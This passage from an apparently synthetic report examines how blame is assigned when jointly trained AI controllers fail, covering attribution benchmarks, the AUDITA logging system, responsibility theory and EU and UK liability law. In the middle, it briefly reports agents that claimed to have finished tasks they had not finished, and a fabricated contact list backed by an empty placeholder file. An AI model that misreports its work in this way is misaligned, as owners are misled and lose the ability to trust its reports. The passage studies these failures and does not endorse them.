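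Saving the weights is safer than relying on seeds to recreate them. *AUDITA* runs its replays one at a time because a server that handles several at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and prevents exact reproduction. Training involves far more calculation than a replay, so a company that keeps only the code and the seed may never recover the old B. If the agents keep learning in service, the log must also link every action to the weights in use at the time.

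### Three ways attribution can fail

Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which an investigation can fail to establish which agent caused an outcome:

1. The trace is incomplete or fragmented. In incident 2, this would happen if nobody had recorded which version of B was running.
2. The trace is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify among many others.
3. There is no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that each seemed reasonable. Incident 1 is similar, since no controller could have prevented the loss by changing its own action.

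They think better record-keeping would solve the first two, and say that harm of the third kind can be attributed only to the participating agents together. This seems too optimistic about the second kind, because complete logs from teams of language models often leave the decisive step in doubt, as the experiments below show. It also seems too pessimistic about the third. In incident 1, replays can show that any two controllers could have prevented the loss, and engineers learn more from that than from a finding against the whole group.

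### Finding the faulty step in teams of language models

Teams of language models are convenient for studying how to name the cause of a failure because much of their work is text. The Who&When benchmark, from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original tests, language models acted as judges and tried to name both. *AUDITA* reports best accuracies of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

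Later judges of the same kind have found the right step more often, but they have not found the right agent more often. *DeFA* (2026) tested three models that read the logs step by step. They named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the right step in 22% to 27%. In about 60% of cases, the step they named was within three steps of the right one, which could at least save an investigator some reading.

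Other researchers have changed the method. *CoLFA* (2026) describes two main strategies for finding the cause of a failure. A model can read the whole log in one pass, perhaps guided by examples of past errors, which takes little compute but is inaccurate on long logs. Or it can pick out suspicious steps and investigate each one, which takes more compute and has brought fairly small gains in accuracy. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures whose causes the researchers had established by injecting faults or replaying runs with changes. The model beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

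*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published methods correctly identify the step that caused the failure in 28% of logs from hand-crafted teams and 52% of logs from automatically generated teams. Always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the first set, and always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the second. On one of these sets, a fixed rule of this kind scored higher than the original benchmark's best result.

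A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures. To create each failure, the researchers replay the start of a successful run exactly and then inject an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they keep only the cases in which the error turns success into failure, so they know which step caused the failure.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, found the exact step in 90.86% of the 6,257 text-based failures, with a program much simpler than a language model. It describes each log entry $i$ by a list of numbers, $\phi_i$, based on the words and short strings of characters in it, and calculates a score:

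$$\rho_i = w^\top \phi_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that the faulty entry scores higher than the others in the same run. On a new run, the program names the entry with the highest score.

The program did much worse on naturally occurring failures. On the 218 in the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it found the right step 27.06% of the time, compared with 18.81% and 11.01% for two other trained methods. These logs were also longer, averaging about 27 entries instead of 6, and the program had far fewer examples to learn from, so the lower score isn't only due to the failures being natural.

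Injected errors can also contain clues that natural ones lack. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*. A simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. In one system, the logs contained no reasoning after the injected error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

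Judges trained on that system's logs learned to depend on this accident. They scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

On another benchmark, which includes both injected and natural errors, a classifier given only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the injected errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which was also given the earlier steps, found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error came from different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Because Duan and colleagues' program also scores each entry separately, its 90.86% may depend partly on similar clues in the wording.

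Results from other systems are closer to the lower figures. *VERSE* (2026) describes a program that named the exact step for 36.9% of injected faults. On 208 failures that people had annotated, 22.6% of its first choices were steps they had flagged, compared with 9.7% for random guessing. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), which tests agents that also work with images and other media, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.26 out of 100 for locating the original error. It scored 2.91 for reconstructing which event led to which, although evidence usually supported its explanations. After a failure among jointly trained agents, an investigator may need the links between events most.

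*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test and the environment before blaming an agent. An engineer can do this by changing one component at a time and checking whether the failure persists. The guide also recommends storing the cause a program suggests separately from the attribution a person signs. At current accuracy, a suggestion can help an engineer decide where to look first, but it shouldn't be recorded as a finding. None of these tests used jointly trained controllers, whose logs are mostly numbers, with no written reasoning for a judge to read.

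### Failures with no decisive step

Some of the errors in these tests may occur because no single step caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures in a simulated customer service task for airlines and shops, each involving one language-model agent. They replayed each run to find the first action after which even the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 failures, or 11.1%, had such an action.

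In the rest, the agent stopped when it could still have reached the goal. The benchmark labels the step where the agent gave up as the decisive one, and that step is usually at the end, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. The same rule did about as well as chance on the failures whose decisive step Naagarajan and Streif could confirm by replay.

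The proportion of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4% across the agents and tasks studied, so 11.1% is not a general estimate. Grid failures might also differ, because an overload that lasts long enough can disconnect a line. The agents' inaction would then make the loss unavoidable at a definite time, even if no single agent had made the decisive choice.

A failure can also involve several errors. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one annotated error in 81.1% of the 143 runs in another benchmark, with an average of about four per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly allows more than one step to be identified as causing a failure, and asks the model to give a reason and a better action for each.

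### From signed messages to a graded verdict

*AUDITA* addresses both the unreliable log and the assumption of a single culprit. Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, of Duke University, designed it for groups of robots, language models and human supervisors that send each other commands. The system works in six stages:

1. Each participant signs its messages with a secret cryptographic key. A message states its author, its content, the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it should have.
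2. At regular intervals, a recorder calculates a short code from all the messages and publishes it. If someone later changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the code.
3. The system sets aside every command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as an order to a robot whose motor was locked.
4. It grades the remaining commands, and any failures to act, using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.
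5. It replays the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a stated margin.
6. Its verdict for each participant has four parts, which come from the law of negligence: what duty applied, whether the participant breached it, whether its conduct caused the outcome, and how much harm resulted.

A participant is culpable only if it both broke a rule and caused the outcome. Because these conditions are separate, the system can also report that a participant met only one of them.

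If the company in the example had registered a duty for every controller to reroute whenever it observes an overload, all three controllers would have breached it in incident 1, and B and C would have breached it in incident 2. Their degrees of responsibility would be the same as under the but-for test. If the company had instead given this duty only to A and B, the analysis of incident 2 would exclude C, because the system counts a failure to act as a possible cause only when a registered duty required the action.

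The choice of duties therefore strongly affects the verdict. When Du and Chen changed only the duty standard, not the causal facts, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict should include its duty standard.

### How well the method did

Du and Chen first tested the system by injecting faults into teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, a verifier and an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers. They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark that simulates incidents in a facility with several robots. The error below is the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect.

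| Method | Error for language-model teams | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| *AUDITA* without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| *AUDITA* with duties | 0.159 | 0.000 |

The 0.159 figure comes from a version without access to the correct answers to the mathematics problems, which would also be unavailable in real use.

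The correct degrees in these tests also depend on duties, which favours the full system. In 95% to 98% of the language-model failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible by this standard, so a judge that named only one culprit could not be fully right. Without duties, the system did no better on these failures than changing one action at a time, and only slightly better on CulpaBench. With the smallest language model, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 compared with 0.111.

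On CulpaBench, a separate program calculated the correct answers by rerunning the simulation. An error of zero is good evidence that the system correctly applies its own definitions, but not that an independent investigator would choose those definitions. Du and Chen based the kinds of incident on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents had two causes that were each sufficient, so they took that kind from legal and philosophical writing.

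One test used 300 simulated accidents that no participant had caused. The system blamed nobody, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". The judges in the main experiments ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, and stronger models may do better. Even so, a company should test any judge on accidents without a culprit before relying on it, because weather alone causes some blackouts.

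The advantage disappeared when replay was impossible. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of the system identified the right agent 40.8% of the time and the right step 32.1% of the time. Judges using the same language model scored between 41.3% and 51.1% for the agent and between 25.5% and 33.7% for the step.

Signing and sealing the record protected it from forgery. In 450 tests, forged entries never affected the signed version, but they always made an innocent participant look responsible in an unsigned copy. If someone deletes entries, the system reports a range of possible degrees of responsibility and identifies who wrote each missing message. This would help with suppliers that might otherwise gain from poor records, though the writer may not be the one who deleted the message. The protection doesn't cover messages deleted before the recorder seals them, or events that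 nobody recorded.

### Which assumptions hold for a grid or a road

The system's guarantees depend on three assumptions: exact replay, a record of all influence between participants, and keys that nobody steals. Exact replay is possible for only part of a power grid. A company that keeps the controllers' weights, seeds and inputs can repeat their decisions, but it can't rerun the weather or the demand for power and has to simulate them.

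When a replay can't be exact, *AUDITA* runs the incident $n$ times with the suspected cause and $n$ times without it. It reports the cause only if the observed risk falls by at least

$$\delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest reduction that counts and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false report. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the second term is about 0.30 for 100 runs of each kind and 0.09 for 1,000. More runs reduce the error from chance but can't correct the simulator. If it overstates a line's capacity, all 1,000 runs will contain the same mistake. They may also average over weather that didn't occur on the day.

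On both grids and roads, agents influence each other in ways the log doesn't record. When A reroutes power, the loads on B's lines change, and B may respond without having received any message. Cars likewise react to each other's movements. Reid and colleagues warn that agents acting independently in a shared environment affect each other through it, and that no single agent sees all of it.

They describe a case in which this happened to language models. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. A log of messages alone would not have shown how the file spread the mistake.

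To measure the effect of unrecorded influence, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation outside the recorded channel. On average, 15.7% of the responsibility then became invisible, but in 1,200 tests the system never assigned anyone too much responsibility. That result may not carry over to jointly trained controllers. In the facility experiments, removing a command from a replay also removes the later commands that cite it, directly or through other messages, but leaves the other commands unchanged.

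Suppose agent A disconnects a line, and agent B responds to the changed loads with a switching action that would be harmful if the line were still connected. If a replay removes A's command but keeps B's, the loss may still occur, and A will seem to have made no difference. But without A's command, B would have seen normal loads and left the switch alone. The investigator must therefore let B's policy choose again from its new observations, as in the replays of Triantafyllou and colleagues. A grid company that records line loads throughout its network could attempt this. On a road, the investigator would also need to know how drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, and their policies aren't stored anywhere.

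The assumption about keys is no harder to meet on a grid or a road than elsewhere, provided each controller has its own key. But a valid signature doesn't show that the controller's sensors were accurate or that its policy was harmless. In one attack, a participant with a valid key issues a harmful command whenever a rule-following participant sends an ordinary message, which makes that message a real cause of the harm. Across 600 incidents that used this attack or a related one, the rule-following participant always received a degree of 1, but the system never found it culpable. Joint training could create a similar dependence without malice if B learned to hold back whenever A sent a particular signal.

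Larger incidents would take too long to analyse exactly. The system took 0.92 seconds for 8 possible causes and 62 seconds for 14, roughly doubling with each added cause. At that rate, 30 causes would take about 47 days. Eleven grid controllers acting every five minutes produce 132 actions in an hour. The system also requires an outcome that occurs at a definite time, so it could analyse a blackout but not the gradual wear that many controllers cause by operating the same switches too often.

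## Deciding which people and companies answer for the outcome

If the records of incident 2 are complete and a replay with the old B clears the overload, the investigator knows that the update made the difference. But the replay doesn't show who should answer for the loss among the people who decided how to retrain B, which tests it had to pass and when to put it into service.

So far in the example, one grid company has done nearly all of this work. Real projects would probably involve several firms, so suppose an integrator bought the three controllers from different suppliers, trained them together and connected them to the company's grid. The company later paid B's supplier to update B. The supplier used the integrator's simulator, in which simple programs stood in for A and C.

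| Who | Decision that bears on incident 2 |
|---|---|
| Designer of the reward | Rewarded the team for clearing overloads, with nothing extra for keeping a third controller ready to help |
| Trainer of the three controllers | Left out cases in which A or B failed to reroute, so C never learned to step in |
| Integrator | Combined the controllers and supplied the simulator for testing updates |
| Updater of B | Retrained B with stand-ins that always rerouted |
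| Deployer (the grid company) | Approved the new B and ran it with the old A and C |
| Operator on shift | Did not reroute the power by hand |

Had almost any of these people decided differently, the loss would probably not have happened, so the but-for test barely shortens the list.

B's updater can argue that the new version passed every test in the integrator's simulator. The updater never had copies of A and C, so it couldn't have tested B with them. It can also argue that C had been useless on this line from the start, so a single fault could already have caused a loss before B was updated.

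The integrator can reply that the system it delivered cleared this overload. If we compare with the policies from before the update, the new B accounts for the whole 100. Anyone who replaces one of three jointly trained controllers should expect to test the replacement with the other two, but nobody asked the integrator for them.

Neither argument depends on what the controllers did. The updater's argument is strong if the integrator had presented the simulator as a sufficient test, but weak if the manual included a warning that each policy depended on its partners. The integrator could have run the decisive test with little effort, but only if someone had told it about the update. An investigator would learn more from the contract, the manual and the emails about the update than from another replay.

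### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little influence, and blaming the whole organisation, which treats the careless and the careful alike. He preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses their contribution. He did not accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who should have known better.

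On this approach, the engineer who retrained B might have a good excuse and the engineer's manager a bad one, if the manager had tried to save time by refusing a request for copies of A and C. In a later essay, Thompson put more weight on the responsibility of the people who design an organisation and ought to correct its defects. In incident 2, those people would include whoever allowed an update without a joint test.

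In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the phrase "many hands" to large groups of AI agents, where they expect accountability to be hard to track. Thompson's questions about excuses make sense only for people, but many of the contributors in these groups are software. An investigator therefore has to trace each agent's contribution back to a human decision before asking those questions.

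Ignorance may become a common excuse. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents built on language models, and several times an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished. An owner who believed such a report would not have known about the failure. But the excuse gets weaker as failures of this kind become better known.

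### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that its maker did not write and its user can't predict. Neither has enough control to be blamed, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Society must then either do without such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

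This argument is fairly weak for incident 2. B's policy stayed fixed once it was in service, so engineers could have tested it as often as they liked. They could not have predicted exactly when B would hold back, but they could have predicted that retraining one of three jointly trained controllers might break their coordination. The argument would be stronger if A, B and C had all kept learning on the live grid, because a test on Monday would then be weak evidence about the policies running on Friday.

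Even then, someone chose to let the agents learn. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), treats such machines as working under human supervision, which leaves responsibility with the people who set their goals and can stop or update them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that these systems create any gap in responsibility. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which, such as demanding an explanation, don't require full control over what happened.

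Matthias's defenders can reply that taking a risk is different from being to blame for the particular harm that follows, especially when everyone took reasonable care. That seems right about blame but wrong about compensation, which a firm can owe without having done anything wrong. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate culpability from the duty to explain one's conduct to others, the duty of institutions to account to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. An insurer could pay everyone harmed in incident 2 without anyone explaining the update or having the job of preventing a similar incident.

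### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a way to stop gaps from arising. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: for any outcome, at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understood what it could do and recognised that others might rightly hold him or her responsible.

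Incident 2 meets neither condition. The company installed B to prevent overloads, but the retraining did nothing to keep B's behaviour tied to that purpose. Tracing fails because the updater understood the new B and the integrator understood the old A and C, but nobody understood the combination. An operator with an off switch would not have fixed either problem, since meaningful control in this sense depends on design and knowledge as well as the power to intervene.

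The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. The grid company may want fewer switching actions to save wear, while its customers want more to avoid blackouts, and the theory doesn't settle whose reasons B should follow. A company might try to meet the tracing condition by writing someone's name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept this, because the person must really understand the system, but they don't say how much understanding is enough.

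### Treating the firm or the system as an agent

Another response to the problem of many hands is to hold the group itself responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options in moral terms, and controls which option it takes. A firm can meet these conditions through its boards, rules and procedures. If only individuals could be held responsible, they warn, people might organise themselves so that no individual did enough wrong to be blamed.

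One objection to fining the grid company is that the fine would fall on shareholders and perhaps customers who had nothing to do with the update, while the manager who refused the joint test went free. List and Pettit reply that holding a firm responsible does not excuse its members, so the company and the manager can both be held responsible, for different things.

List extends the comparison to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He thinks artificial systems might one day qualify as responsible agents, as companies do. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone else has accepted liability. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect that agents could form groups resembling corporations. A, B and C are far from being such a group. Together they do things that none of them could do alone, but they can't weigh moral reasons and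 own nothing to pay with, so calling them a group agent would only draw attention away from the firms.

### The human nearest to the accident

The operator is the easiest person to blame, because the log will show that they had an override button and didn't press it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even though that person had little real control. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

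In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car, which had a single automated driving system rather than jointly trained agents. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. The system was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, some months earlier, had cut the crew from two operators to one.

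The board nevertheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

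The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a clear task and did not do it, so she was not just a scapegoat. But people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber was in a much better position to plan for this than she was. An investigator of incident 2 should ask how long the operator had to intervene, what the screen showed, and whether anyone had mentioned that the new B was untested with its partners. Otherwise, the finding that the operator failed to intervene may be true but leave out most of what went wrong.

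### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties before any harm occurs, mainly to a system's provider and deployer. The provider develops the system or has it developed, then supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. The Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation.

As of December 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes electricity supply and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If incident 2 happened today,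 the grid company's main duty under the Act would be to support its staff's understanding of AI, without having to bring them to any particular level of knowledge.

The three controllers might not count as high-risk even after 2027. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises draft guidance from May 2026 that sets three conditions for high-risk status. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, the use must concern infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and a government must have designated the deployer as a critical entity. The draft includes systems that adjust traffic lights to protect road safety or detect anomalies in grid stability. It excludes a system that forecasts demand to optimise a grid whose safety functions are separate.

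Controllers that clear overloads seem closer to the included examples, because an overload can damage a line. But a supplier might market B as a way to cut costs, and the July 2026 regulation excludes systems used only for optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the provider's material promotes a high-risk use. The original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, which might exclude controllers that run the grid.

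If the controllers did qualify, the provider would have to build in automatic logging and design the system so that people could understand its limits, resist the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's side. The grid company would have to:

- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
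- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it seemed to present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

These duties make it harder to treat the operator as a crumple zone, since the company would have to show that its operator had the means to intervene. They would be less useful for tracing the fault, because the logging requirement covers the system's operation, whereas B's bad habit came from its retraining. The company might also have lawfully deleted the logs if an inquiry began a year later.

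The Act's rules on modifications apply most directly to the dispute between the updater and the integrator. Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A substantial modification is, roughly, one that the original provider did not plan for in its safety assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Retraining B could well qualify, depending on what the integrator had planned for.

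Under the July 2026 regulation, the original provider must then hand over the technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. The integrator would therefore have had to let the updater test B with A and C. An original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that exception would not help an integrator whose system was high-risk from the start. Providers must also agree in writing with their component suppliers on the information and access they need, and a breach of either duty can now bring a fine. If these rules had applied, one of the two firms would probably have had a much weaker argument.

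### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

People harmed by a defective product can claim under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, without proving that anyone was careless. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting it into national law. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software was a product. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a claim about the updated B might fall under the new rules and a claim about C under the old ones.

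The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damaged property, or lost data. Property used solely for work isn't covered, nor is purely financial loss. After incident 2, a family whose appliances burned out in a power surge could have a claim. A factory that lost a day's production would not, and neither would the grid company for its own lost revenue.

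A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider several factors that closely fit B, including the foreseeable effect of other products that will be connected to the product, its ability to keep learning, and, if it is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so. A controller that works only with partners that always reroute does badly on the first and last of these.

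The directive also answers Matthias's argument, at least where money is concerned. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available, though countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence would fail in incident 2, because an ordinary test with the real A and C would have exposed the fault.

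#### Who would be liable for incident 2

B's supplier would be the most likely defendant. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability if the defect probably arose after they supplied the product, but not if it came from a software update within their control. If the grid company had substantially changed B by retraining it without the supplier's consent, the company would count as the manufacturer of the modified B.

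The integrator made the combined system, so it is liable for a defective component that it built in or agreed to. This includes the new B only if the integrator authorised the update or could still supply updates itself. Merely making an update technically possible doesn't count as agreeing to it.

C's supplier has a good defence. A component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect in the whole product comes from that product's design or from the integrator's instructions, and C did what the integrator had trained it to do. An injured person could argue that the supplier failed to provide an update that C needed to remain safe. But C had not become less safe, so this claim looks weak unless the supplier knew that C could not help on this line.

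The operator is not on the list, because only businesses in the supply chain can be liable under the directive. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a mistake by the operator, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. National law on negligence still applies to operators and their employers.

#### Proving the case

The injured person bears the burden of proof but could hardly reconstruct the training of three neural networks. Once the claim is plausible, the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and require it in an understandable form. For incident 2, that evidence could include the simulator's stand-ins and the test results for the new B.

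Courts must also presume certain facts, although the defendant can try to disprove them:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | The product was defective |
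| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof would be excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for jointly trained agents. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even prove that the case is excessively difficult. A family could perhaps succeed by showing that the loss followed soon after an update that nobody had tested with A and C. The supplier would then want a full replay to rebut the presumption, so good records protect a careful supplier. The AI Act's six-month minimum is a poor guide to how long to keep them, because an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible firm, and the outer limit is normally ten years.

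### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on its contract or on national law, which usually means proving that someone was at fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the AI's harmful output or failure to act.

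If the factory could show that the grid company had negligently approved the new B without a joint test, the presumption might have linked that negligence to B's holding back unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The factory now has to prove the link under its own country's rules, and some countries limit claims for purely financial loss.

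### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK has taken a different approach for road vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act doesn't cover power grids, so suppose instead that A, B and C each drive a car in Great Britain, and that two of them, B and C, fail to brake, causing a crash that either could have prevented.

Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and a company must take responsibility for it as the authorised self-driving entity. That company must ensure the car keeps driving safely and legally, including after updates. The regulator can fine the company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. A licensed company must oversee journeys in cars with nobody in charge on board, such as robotaxis.

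The Act largely removes the crumple zone for the person in the driving seat, who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but must take over when it gives a proper warning. The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers only authorised cars and hers was a test vehicle. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, even partly, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim in the example could claim from the insurer of B's car or the insurer of C's car.

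Naming one responsible company for each car addresses the problem of many hands within that car. It works less well when a failure arises from how several cars interact. If three different companies are responsible for cars A, B and C, each car may have passed its own safety test, but no company is clearly responsible for how the three behave together. A fleet under a single company would avoid this difficulty.

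### Paying the victim and dividing the bill

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the EU directive makes them jointly and severally liable. An injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them without showing how much each contributed. The firm that pays can then claim against the others under national law. Contracts between the firms can't reduce what the injured person receives.

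Suppose that households suffered the whole loss of 100, that all of it is damage the directive covers, and that a court finds both B's updater and the integrator liable. The households receive 100 in each of these cases, but the firms end up paying very different amounts:

| Situation | Integrator finally pays | Updater finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| National law splits the loss equally | 50 | 50 |
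| The firms had agreed to use the policies from before the update as the baseline | 0 | 100 |
| The updater is a small firm, and the integrator had waived its right to recover from it | 100 | 0 |
| The updater is insolvent | 100 | 0 |

The directive expressly allows the waiver in the third row for small software firms, because the maker of the whole product is liable anyway. The waiver could leave the updater with little financial reason to test B properly, so an integrator that agrees to one should insist on running the joint test itself.

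The blame rules matter only in the first two rows, and even there a court does not have to use any of them. Firms that want a particular rule should therefore agree on it before the first update, when they don't yet know which of them the rule will favour.

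## Deciding when an agent should call a human operator

The operator on shift during incident 2 could have rerouted the power by hand, but none of the three controllers gave a warning. An agent escalates when it hands a decision, or a warning about one, to an operator. If agents rarely escalate, operators may not learn of a problem until the blackout, but agents that escalate constantly leave operators no attention for the important calls.

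### When a call is worth its cost

A call is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

$$p \times L \times f > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance of failure if nobody calls, $L$ is the loss from a failure, $f$ is the chance that the operator can fix the problem in time, and $c$ is the loss from calling, including the value of whatever else the operator would have been doing. In the grid example, $L$ is 100. If $f$ is 80% and $c$ is 5, a controller should call whenever the chance of failure is above 5/80, or 6.25%. At that threshold, calling would break even although 15 out of 16 calls would be about failures that would not have happened.

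Both $p$ and $f$ change as a failure approaches. An hour ahead, a controller might estimate an 8% chance of a blackout and an 80% chance that the operator could prevent it, so a call is worth 6.4. Five minutes ahead, those chances might be 60% and 5%, so a call is worth 3. A controller that waits until it is fairly certain of a failure will often call too late for the operator to prevent it.

The rule also depends on accurate estimates of the chance of failure. If the true chance is 10% but a controller estimates 3%, it may not call the operator even when the call would cost 5 and have an expected benefit of 8. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies this problem in language models, with a stronger model in the operator's place. The weaker model keeps updating its estimated chance of success and hands over the task when doing so has the higher expected value. The paper proves that the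 method's success depends on calibration, meaning that tasks given a 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time. It leaves open whether the signals from current language models are calibrated well enough.

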